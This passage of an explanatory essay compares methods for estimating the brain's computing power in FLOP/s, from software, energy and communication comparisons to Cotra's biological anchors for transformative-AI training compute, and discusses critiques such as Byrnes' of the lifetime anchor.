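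The value of *s* is even harder to justify, because the share of an area's activity that a program can predict need not be the share of the area's work that it does. Networks trained to recognise objects predict some of the activity in V1. In one study of 307 monkey neurons, the picture shown accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons. In that half, it accounted for about 28% on average, and a network could predict about half of that. Multiplying the three fractions (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5) gives 7% of the variation in V1. There may also be no separate piece of cortex that corresponds to the program, because in mice, the same V1 neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements.

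Carlsmith compared the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?", a variant of an analogy by Nick Beckstead. Both move loads, but a horse also uses the same legs to jump, kick and keep its balance. Carlsmith doubted that "at least a millionth" is a sensible answer, and a billionth would be no better, because the legs may have no part that does what the wheelbarrow does.

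He put very little weight on these estimates, but took them as weak evidence that his range from counting synapses, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, isn't far too low. To get much more than 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, one has to assume that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the FLOP/s needed to do the work of 1% of V1.

Other writers have applied the same method to other tasks. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer who now writes about AI, made the first two estimates in this table in 2019, and Kurzweil made the third in 2005.

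| Task | Software's FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech | 10^9 | more than 0.1% | less than 10^12 |
| Translating a sentence a second | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |
| Locating sounds | 10^11 | 0.1% | 10^14 |

Different assumptions about the share of the brain that does each task account for much of the difference between these results. The program that locates sounds needs as much computation as the translator, but Kurzweil assumes a share one-tenth the size of Drexler's, so his estimate for the whole brain is ten times as high.

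### Better software lowers the estimate

In 2020 EfficientDet-D7, a new program for locating objects in a picture, did better than the previous best program while using a thirteenth of the FLOP. Switching to the new program would have divided an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s based on the older one by 13, assuming the same share of the brain, even though the brain had not changed.

Carlsmith's middle estimate would also fall, from between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s to between 10^14 and 10^15, if someone trained an equally good classifier that needs a tenth of the computation. Each such program lowers the amount of computation known to be sufficient for the task itself. But an estimate scaled up from it describes what engineers could build at a certain date, so it is a findable figure. It also assumes that software for the brain's other work, much of which nobody had written when these estimates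 were made, would need the same FLOP/s per unit of brain.

The estimate also depends on the choice of program. The LessWrong post *Estimating brain equivalent compute from image recognition* uses CoAtNet-7, a classifier that takes 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per image, 2,600 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. At ten images a second, that makes 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. V1 has about 0.3% of the brain's neurons, so if the program did all of V1's work, scaling up by neuron count would give 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The same calculation with EfficientNet-B2 gives 3 × 10^12. The post concludes that the comparison's starting assumption, that software already covers a whole brain region, is false because the visual cortex does much more than recognise still pictures.

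### A language model

A language model does a much wider range of work than an image classifier, so it may seem a better program to compare with a brain. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs about 2 FLOP per weight in use, one multiplication and one addition. A model that uses 10^11 weights and writes ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, therefore needs

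2 × 10^11 × 10 = 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

This leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

Singh, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a model with 400 billion weights (which engineers also call parameters) that anyone can download. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that it selects some groups of its weights for each token and leaves the others idle. It uses only 13 billion weights at a time, so at ten tokens a second it needs

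2 × 1.3 × 10^10 × 10 = 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s,

about a four-thousandth of the usual brain figure of 10^15. If we mistakenly counted all 400 billion weights, we would get 8 × 10^12, thirty times as much.

To estimate the brain's computing power from this figure, we have to divide it by the share of human ability that the model matches. A share of 10% gives 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and a share of 0.1% gives 2.6 × 10^14. To reach 10^15, the share would have to be 0.026%. Nobody knows how to measure this share. The model can write in more languages than almost anyone speaks but can't tie a shoelace, and we have no common unit for adding up such abilities. Test scores don't provide one. A model that answers 80% of an exam's questions hasn't matched 80% of the brain of someone who answers them all, because answering the rest might take a model a hundred times the size.

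The speed of ten tokens a second is also arbitrary. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a person solves a problem in an hour and the model needs 36,000 tokens to solve it, ten tokens a second is just fast enough to match the person. If the model needs 360,000 tokens, it must write a hundred a second, which takes 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. So the model's FLOP/s figure depends on the problem, even though its FLOP per token stays the same.

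We don't need the share to say how much computation is enough for a particular task. If the model does the task as well as a person in the same time, its FLOP/s are enough, provided that the machine also has enough memory for all 400 billion weights. We can't infer from this how much computation would be enough for the tasks the model can't do. Dividing by a share is an attempt to include those tasks, and it assumes that they would need proportionally as much computation as the tasks the model can do.

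### What the brain's energy supply allows

Physics might provide a limit that doesn't depend on any program. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer can't erase information without giving off heat. Suppose that a memory cell contains either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states before and has one afterwards. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow this reduction in disorder unless disorder increases somewhere else, so the cell has to release some heat into its surroundings. The minimum energy for each erased bit is

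*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. The brain operates at about 310 kelvin, or 37 °C, which makes the minimum about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, put the limit at 1.6 × 10^22 because he used 1.3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, less than half the value the formula gives at body temperature. Both limits are higher than the brain could reach, since cells also spend energy on maintenance and on carrying signals.

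Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. When a chip adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the 8-bit result, it replaces 16 bits with 8. At 8 erased bits per operation, an ideal computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could perform about 9 × 10^20 operations a second. Real circuits also erase their intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient current design for multiplying two *n*-bit numbers erases 8*n*^2 bits, which is 512 for 8-bit numbers. This lowers the maximum to about 10^19 multiplications a second.

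These ceilings apply to ordinary computer arithmetic, which the brain probably doesn't do. The number of bits the brain erases therefore doesn't determine how many FLOP/s would be enough to do its tasks.

Some calculations take a great deal of arithmetic but don't have to erase anything. For example, 3,599 is the product of the prime numbers 59 and 61. The product determines the two primes and vice versa, so going from one to the other loses no information. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the primes takes an enormous number of steps, but Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for doing it. In principle, a computer can do any calculation almost without erasing bits if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards, which takes some extra time and memory.

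Carlsmith extended his bridge example to explain this, with mortar standing for bit erasures and bricks for FLOP. Suppose each brick needs a pound of mortar, and an old bridge contains no more than 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another, but if it is made of steel, we can't infer from the amount of mortar how many bricks would do the same job.

Matching the brain takes no more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if two further premises are true. The first is that the smallest useful step in the brain's computation erases at least one bit on average. The second is that one FLOP, on average, is enough to reproduce what matters about such a step.

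Two physicists Carlsmith consulted, Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, expected something like both premises to be true. Riedel pointed out that the brain takes in a huge amount of sensory detail and has to discard most of it to reach a few answers, such as whether to dodge a rock to the left or right. Paul Christiano was less sure that erasing bits is the natural way to compute. If evolution had access to useful steps that don't erase bits, brains could have relied on them from the start.

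The second premise can fail even for a simple model of the brain. Sandberg cites a study of a network of model neurons that lost about one bit per neuron for each spike. At one spike a second, 10^11 neurons would lose 10^11 bits a second, far below Landauer's limit. But each neuron also adds up the inputs from its 1,000 or more synapses. With one FLOP per arriving spike, a simulation would need at least 10^14 FLOP/s, so a FLOP/s figure based on the bits lost in this model would be at least 1,000 times too low to run it. The study measured how quickly a network loses information about its past, which may not include every bit that a living cell erases.

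A better reason to think that the limit holds is that brain cells use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP. Breaking down one ATP molecule releases about 25*kT*, 36 times the minimum for erasing a bit. A spike in the cortex uses more than a billion of these molecules. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten to do anything as useful as a FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, so on this argument 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough.

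Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, thought it possible that some processes in the brain waste almost no energy. Carlsmith nevertheless thought it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He noted that the argument from wasted energy doesn't really use Landauer's principle, because it compares the energy of a step in the brain with the usefulness of a FLOP, and 0.69*kT* has no special role in that comparison.

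If the limit holds, some of the figures from earlier sections are too high to be requirements for doing the brain's tasks. Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^25 FLOP/s for following the chemicals in cells and 10^43 FLOP/s for following single molecules are both above the limit, though they could still be correct estimates of what those simulations would take.

Other estimates divide the brain's power by the measured energy of an event instead of a physical minimum. In 1989 Ralph Merkle took the energy a nerve fibre uses to pass a signal from one gap in its insulation to the next, 5 × 10^−15 joules. With 10 watts, the brain can afford 2 × 10^15 of these jumps a second. The physicist Karlheinz Meier divided the brain's 20 watts between spikes and synapses:

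10^11 neurons × 1 spike per second × 10^−10 joules = 10 watts

10^15 synapses × 1 signal per second × 10^−14 joules = 10 watts

These figures set a much lower ceiling on the number of events than Landauer's principle does. If each synaptic signal uses 10^−14 joules, the brain's full 20 watts could power only 2 × 10^15 of them a second. But the figures don't establish how many FLOP it takes to reproduce each event, which is also the problem with counting synapses.

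Energy comparisons can also mislead in the other direction. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the abilities of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, over half of the power that humanity uses. Sandberg calculated that at the average efficiency of computers then in use, 25 billionths of a joule per operation, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain. Krauss's figure follows only if the brain needs that many operations, so it can't be evidence for that number.

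### Following connections instead of doing arithmetic

A large computer often spends more time and energy moving data than doing arithmetic. Engineers use a test called Graph 500 to measure how well supercomputers move data. The computer builds a huge random network, or graph, of points and links. It then picks a starting point and finds every point connected to it, first those one link away, then those two links away, and so on. The computer runs 64 such searches, and its score is the number of links it follows per second, called traversed edges per second (TEPS).

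A brain can't take this test, but neurons and synapses also form a network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) compared this with Sequoia, the supercomputer that held the record at the time with 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. By this measure, the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

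The comparison assumes that following a link in the test is about as hard as passing on a spike. But each point in the test has about 32 links, while AI Impacts puts the average for a neuron at 3,600 to 6,400. A computer can also store and search many different networks, while a brain sends signals only through its own. AI Impacts suggests treating the result as a minimum for simulating a brain at the level of neurons and their connections, since the simulation would have to pass on at least that many spikes.

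AI Impacts also converts TEPS to FLOP/s. In eight leading supercomputers, speed on the search test was roughly proportional to speed at arithmetic. The median ratio was 1.9 × 10^9 TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP/s per TEPS. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

This estimate uses the same count of spikes through synapses as the estimates in the previous section, so it is not independent of them. The difference is that it assigns about 530 FLOP to each spike, where Carlsmith assigns between 1 and 100. The 530 comes from how engineers divided their budgets between arithmetic and wiring in a few machines of the time, not from anything that happens at a synapse, and different machines would give a different figure for the brain. AI Impacts has not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio.

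### One chip against one brain

Christiano suggested a more general argument from communication. Suppose two computers move data about equally well, but we know the arithmetic speed of only one. Without other information, our best guess should be that the other is about as fast, because a designer who is good at one part is probably good at the rest. Carlsmith compares this to two bakers. If Bob's cheesecake crust is as good as Maria's, we should expect his filling to be about as good too.

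To apply this to the brain, Christiano estimated how much information a spike carries. If a neuron fires about once a second and its spikes are precise to a millisecond, each spike could come at any of about 1,000 moments, and specifying which one takes about 10 bits. With 10^11 neurons, this comes to roughly 10^11 bytes a second, most of which travel only to nearby cells. He estimated that about 10^9 bytes a second travel long distances.

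The table compares these figures with Carlsmith's figures for the V100 chip and adds memory, counting one byte per synapse. The last two columns show how many V100s would match the brain on each resource and those chips' combined FLOP/s, at 10^14 per chip.

| Resource | V100 | Brain | V100s needed | Their FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 3 × 10^11 bytes/s | 10^9 bytes/s | 1/300 | 3 × 10^11 |
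| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes/s | 10^11 bytes/s | 1/10 | 10^13 |
| Memory | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3,000 to 30,000 | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 |

The V100 is far ahead of the brain on communication and far behind it on memory. Applying Christiano's argument to one row at a time would give estimates from 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the same brain, a ten-million-fold range. The brain also uses much less power, 20 watts to the chip's 300. A cluster of 3,000 V100s, enough to match the lower memory figure, would use about 900,000 watts.

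Even for communication alone, which system comes out ahead depends on what one counts. Christiano counts each spike once, when the neuron sends it. But a V100 simulating the brain has to fetch a synaptic weight from memory each time a spike arrives at a synapse. With 10^14 arrivals a second and one byte per weight, this requires 10^14 bytes a second, a hundred times the chip's memory bandwidth. The brain doesn't need to fetch weights because it stores each one at the synapse that uses it.

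Matching the brain's memory also gives different FLOP/s figures with different chips. As calculated earlier, storing 10^14 one-byte weights would take about 350 of NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips. Together they would have 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, four times the total for the 3,000 or so V100s that would hold the same weights. Chip makers have increased arithmetic speed faster than memory, so storing weights for the same synapses now gives a higher FLOP/s figure.

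Moravec relied on such a ratio in 1998. He had noticed that computers through the decades had about one byte of memory for each instruction they could carry out per second. He gave the brain 10^14 bytes, one for each synapse, and was pleased that this matched the 10^14 instructions per second he had estimated from the retina. The match depended on the computers of his time. A V100 has about 0.0003 bytes for each FLOP/s. At that ratio, 10^14 bytes would correspond to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and Moravec's two estimates would differ by a factor of 3,000.

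A more careful argument would be based on how evolution should have divided the brain's energy and space between arithmetic and communication. If a brain could perform the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s but moved as little data as Christiano estimates, much of its capacity for arithmetic would probably go unused for lack of data. Natural selection should then have favoured brains with less arithmetic and more wiring, which is a reason to doubt that the brain's figure is so high. Making this argument precise would require working out how much a brain gains from a little more arithmetic or communication, which probably varies from task to task. Carlsmith hadn't checked Christiano's estimates and put little weight on them, but thought the approach was worth pursuing.

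## How is a brain figure turned into training compute for transformative AI?

The earliest forecasters left training compute out and asked only when a given budget would buy a machine as powerful as a brain.

### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

Moravec estimated when $1,000 would buy a computer that matched his figure for the brain, 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). He expected supercomputers to reach that level sooner, but thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what millions of people can already do. The largest computers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars, which is very roughly 100 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS for the same price would take a millionfold improvement, or about 20 doublings. Computing power had doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and every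 12 months in the late 1990s, so 20 doublings would take 20 to 30 years, and Moravec's estimate was the 2020s.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) used a brain figure 200 times as high, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and still predicted that the same $1,000 would buy that much computing in 2023. When the price of computing halves every year, a tenfold error in the brain figure moves the date by only about three years. Kurzweil also assumed that future machines would specialise in neural-network calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, and this made his predicted date about six years earlier.

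Each man also added a premise about software. Moravec assumed that AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do. In robot vision, 1 MIPS had been enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of grey shades and 100 MIPS to follow a road. In their exchange of comments, Moravec and Hanson (1998) discussed whose computer sets the pace. Hanson asked whether, if it is the median researcher's, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. The robot vision results can't settle this, because researchers gained experience as well as faster computers over those thirty years.

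Kurzweil called adequate hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. Researchers would first scan a frozen brain slice by slice. By 2030 they would be able to send robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living brain.

Moravec's and Kurzweil's premises require different brain figures. Moravec's requires the compute used by a program that researchers could realistically find, but his figure of 10^14 was for very efficient programs. Kurzweil's requires the compute needed to run a brain-like copy. His count of calculations at the connections between neurons roughly measures this, if a copy can leave out most of what happens inside the cells.

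Moravec did see that training might need bigger machines. He imagined that manufacturers would train on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, then copy the results into every robot. A year of training on such a machine would take about 3 × 10^24 instructions, but his forecast didn't include a total for training. Ajeya Cotra thinks this omission was the main gap in the older forecasts. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she said they underestimated how hard it is to find the brain's program once you have a computer that could run it.

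### From a brain to a model

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast. She asked how many FLOP it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a single model that would have this effect if people ran copies of it everywhere. Her six "anchors" are six ways of guessing that number from biology.

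Four of the six start with the size of the model. Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, the central estimate from counting spikes through synapses, and raised it to 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second" for the model. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, so the unit measures computation per amount of data, however fast the model runs. *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her report by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, repeats her example of a model that uses 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second. People read three or four words a second, so the model uses as many FLOP per subjective second as a person.

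The extra factor of ten comes from two rough judgements. The first is that human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, at least initially. Cameras are bulkier and more expensive to make than eyes, and solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but are far more expensive to manufacture. Cotra added a couple of orders of magnitude for this. She then subtracted one order of magnitude because a transformative model wouldn't have to do everything a brain does.

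This step needs an estimate of the FLOP that a model found by training with 2020 methods would use. The brain figure, as Cotra described it to Filan, is a budget sufficient to do what the brain does. Only her factor of ten connects the two quantities, and it comes from comparisons of technology with nature, involving cameras and leaves, not from measurements of AI systems.

The next step is to estimate how many parameters (weights) such a model would have. A typical neural network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. Cotra guessed that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. For comparison, people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, and a synapse receives a spike about 0.1 to 2 times a second. Multiplying FLOP per parameter by inputs per second gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so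 a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per second could have anywhere from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra divided 10^16 by about 30 and settled on 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is close to the number of synapses in a brain.

### How much experience the model needs

Cotra's formula for training compute is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α,

where *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *P* is the number of parameters and *H* is the "horizon length", the number of subjective seconds in one data point. The last part, *K* × *P*^α, is the number of data points. Her worked example uses *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8, values based on learning theory and on the record of existing networks. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, this gives

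1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 data points,

or about two per parameter.

The horizon length is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes this definition as the earliest discussion of horizons in AI that its authors know of. A language model that predicts the next word can be scored after each word, so its data points are about a word long. A program that plays the strategy game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game before it can be scored on whether it won. A student who works on a problem for an hour and then looks up the answer has a horizon of an hour. For evolution, a data point is an animal's life up to the time it reproduces or fails to.

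Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 32 years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into short, medium and long horizons, each spanning a factor of 1,000, with midpoints of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. Each band makes a separate anchor.

Cotra argued for a long horizon on the grounds that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as people do. The standard training method is nowhere near that. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read. AlphaStar, a StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 years of play, while human professionals need a few years. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning method as efficient as a person's by hand. They would more likely have to train a model until it became good at learning (meta-learning),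 as evolution did over many generations. That training could need a long horizon because it may take months or years of experience to tell which of two learners is better.

Several methods can also shorten the horizon. A teacher can reward a good step immediately, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth long before the dentist sees the result, or a model can imitate experts. Skills learned with a short horizon may also carry over to long tasks. OpenAI's Dota program, for example, played very well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

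Most tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's models, which uses no brain measurements, a share *q* of the training data goes to one-second skills, the same share of what is left goes to ten-second skills, and so on, with the remainder going to billion-second skills. Lowering *q* from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, a factor of about 150,000.

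For the short horizon, the central values multiply to

10^16 × 32 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

The medium and long horizons are each 1,000 times longer than the one before, which gives 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^38. Cotra multiplied probability distributions instead of single values, and her medians are lower, at about 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38. Epoch AI's summary lists 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37. A tenfold difference matters little here because Cotra's combined estimate covers about 22 orders of magnitude.

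### The genome, a lifetime and evolution

Cotra's genome anchor keeps the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and the long horizon but replaces the parameter count. Evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and the human genome contains only about 750 megabytes. So she gave the model 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte, which reduces the number of data points to about 2 × 10^10. Each data point lasts about five years on average. Her median estimate of training compute is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

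The genome anchor uses the same findable figure as the three neural network anchors, but the figure suits it less well. The model would perform about 10^7 FLOP per parameter each second, while Cotra's range for ordinary networks goes up to only 1,000. In 2020, nobody knew how to design such a model. Cotra found it more plausible that the genome's size limits how much of an ordinary network's training must involve long horizons.

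Cotra also tested the idea on the smaller problem of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game in an hour as well as a person can. She assumed that the model would need 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters, so training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million. (Her printed formula has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but the result matches 3 × 10^9.) If one hour of play for each byte of a genome were enough, training would cost under $3 million. Someone would probably have built the model by 2020 at that price. Nobody had, so she counted this as evidence against the genome anchor.

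The lifetime anchor skips parameters and data points. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

That is only ten times what AlphaStar's training took. Cotra then multiplied by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, which raised her median to 10^27 FLOP. She did this partly because AI models already needed far more data than a human life provides, and partly because making something artificially tends to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as nature uses. She also ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of anything below 10^27, because a company would probably have trained a transformative model already if it took so little compute. This raised her median to 10^28.

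This calculation needs a figure for a brain that is still learning. If Marblestone is right about how much extra computation learning takes, a figure for an adult brain that has finished learning would underestimate the computation in a lifetime. Carlsmith allowed for learning, so 10^15 has roughly the right meaning here, but the allowance for learning matters most in this calculation and has weak support.

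For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in all the nervous systems that have existed since the first neurons, about 600 million years or 10^16 seconds ago. She took the average ancestor to be about as small as a nematode, a tiny roundworm, with 10^4 FLOP/s, and assumed that 10^21 were alive at any time:

10^4 FLOP/s × 10^21 animals × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

This sum doesn't include the human brain. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each would add 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and people didn't exist for most of evolutionary history.

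The sum requires the compute needed to simulate all these animals well enough for evolution to produce something like us again, but its input is a synapse count for *C. elegans*. The worm has about 7,500 synapses, which at roughly one FLOP/s each gives about 10^4 FLOP/s. Nobody had a simulated worm that behaved like a real one, so nobody had shown that this is enough for even a single worm.

Simulating evolution would also require simulating the animals' surroundings. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected estimates of how much compute this would add. One ranges from 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. Another, for simulating the whole Earth at the molecular level, is 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt also distinguish the compute evolution took to produce human intelligence from the compute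 people would need to repeat the process with modern methods. Cotra thought people could use much less compute than evolution did, with smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness, but she left her median at 10^41 FLOP, partly to allow for compute she might have missed.

### Where the seventeen orders of magnitude come from

The table multiplies the central values for each anchor and compares the product with Cotra's median. The weights are her probabilities that each anchor is about right. The remaining 10% is her probability that training takes more compute than any of the anchors implies.

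| Anchor | Central values | Product, FLOP | Cotra's median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^15 × 10^9 | 10^24 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^16 × 32 × 6.5 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^16 × 1.7 × 10^8 × 2 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 6.5 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 | 15% |
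| Evolution | 10^25 × 10^16 | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10% |

The gap between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP comes entirely from what one counts as training, not from uncertainty about the brain. Both calculations assume about one FLOP/s per synapse, so if the true value were 100, both results would rise by the same factor and the ratio between them wouldn't change. The worms' 10^25 FLOP/s equals that of 10^10 human brains. Evolution therefore amounts to 10^10 brains running for 10^16 seconds, while a lifetime is one brain running for 10^9 seconds. The number of brains accounts for ten of the seventeen orders of magnitude between the two results, and the running time accounts for the other seven.

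Assumptions about learning also account for most of the gap between the compute used in a human lifetime and the neural network anchors. The long-horizon model uses ten times as many FLOP per subjective second as a brain, but it trains for 2 × 10^22 subjective seconds, or 20 trillion human lifetimes. Even with a short horizon, it trains for 20 million lifetimes.

The brain figure matters more in the neural network anchors than in the other three, because it enters the calculation twice. If the brain needs ten times as many FLOP/s, the model needs ten times as many FLOP per subjective second. It also gets ten times as many parameters, which take about six times (10^0.8) as many data points to train. Training compute therefore rises about 63-fold (10^1.8). In the other three anchors, a tenfold change in the FLOP assigned to each synapse changes the result only tenfold. Going from the bottom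 to the top of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, multiplies the compute for a neural network anchor by 16 million, a larger change than going from a short horizon to a long one.

The weights are judgements, and Cotra told Filan that most of the criticism she received was about them. She had tried giving all six anchors equal weight and found that the median date for transformative AI hardly changed, although the chance of it arriving within five or ten years did.

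To get from FLOP to dates, she had to forecast how much computing people could afford. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that spending on a single training run could grow to 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions led her to a median date of about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later analysis that found she had underestimated how fast computing power and algorithms would improve.

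### Did evolution do part of the training?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, thinks Cotra dismissed the lifetime anchor too quickly. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes (2021) assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks. He also assumes that people could understand this algorithm and that someone will eventually work it out, though nobody has yet. He doesn't fully endorse these assumptions.

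If so, much of the evidence against the lifetime anchor is irrelevant. The large amount of text used to train GPT-3 is little evidence about a method that learns as efficiently as a person because it is the method people use. It is also unsurprising that no company has trained a transformative model for the price of 10^24 FLOP, about $10 million in 2019, since nobody has discovered the algorithm this would require.

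Byrnes also thinks Cotra's factor of 1,000 counts the inefficiency of human technology twice. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer needs, so it includes the computer's disadvantage. At 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, his rough figure for the hardware of the time, a computer performing 10^15 FLOP/s uses 200,000 watts, while the brain uses 20. Multiplying by Cotra's 1,000 as well would raise the computer's power to 200 million watts.

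Byrnes suspected that the right factor is well below 1. Some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons only produce a steady rhythm. A programmer who understood such a circuit could replace it with one line of code that computes a sine wave, which takes far less arithmetic than simulating the neurons. He considered it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that training a transformative model this way would cost under $10 million.

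The double-counting objection holds for the comparison between natural and artificial objects, and it applies equally to the camera and leaf examples used to support the factor of ten in the other anchors. But it doesn't justify removing the whole factor of 1,000. Part of that factor allows for what babies may have from birth, such as a sense of what faces look like, how objects move or how languages are built. Engineers who didn't know how to build these in would have to find them by trial and error or make the model learn them.

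The main reply to Byrnes is that evolution did part of the training. A new neural network starts with random weights, while a newborn starts with a brain that hundreds of millions of years of selection have made good at learning. On this view, GPT-3's 3,000 years of reading should be compared with a childhood plus some share of the evolution before it. Cotra described the lifetime anchor to Filan in similar terms, as the compute training would take if someone could simply write down the baby's algorithm for development.

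Byrnes thinks evolution did supply something. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two systems. One learns from experience during life, like a neural network that starts with random weights. The other is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and rewards that determine what the first one learns. The size of the genome supports the idea that most of an adult's knowledge comes from experience. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 10^14 weights would take up more than 100,000 times as much space as the genome, so evolution can't have set them one by one.

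But a small result can take a long search to find. Guessing a six-digit safe combination may take a million attempts. Likewise, a 750-megabyte genome could contain a learning algorithm that took most of 10^41 FLOP to discover. Whether engineers need any of that computation depends on how they find the algorithm. If neuroscientists can work it out by studying the brain, as Byrnes hopes, finding it will take years of research but very few FLOP. If engineers have to search for it by training one candidate after another, each attempt will take a single lifetime's computation, 10^24 FLOP.

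## Where do estimates confuse one meaning with another?

Cotra multiplied an estimate of the brain's computing power by ten to guess how much a trained model would use, and she said that these were different quantities. Other writers have substituted one quantity for another without saying so, or without noticing. Correcting the substitution can reverse a conclusion, though sometimes it makes little difference.

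### A rate compared with a total

A participant in an online chat once asked how much training compute human-level AI would need. The participant wrote that the brain uses about 10^16 "flops" and that GPT-3 took about 10^23 "flops" to train, ten million times as many. People therefore seemed to have enough computing power already, yet nobody had built such an AI.

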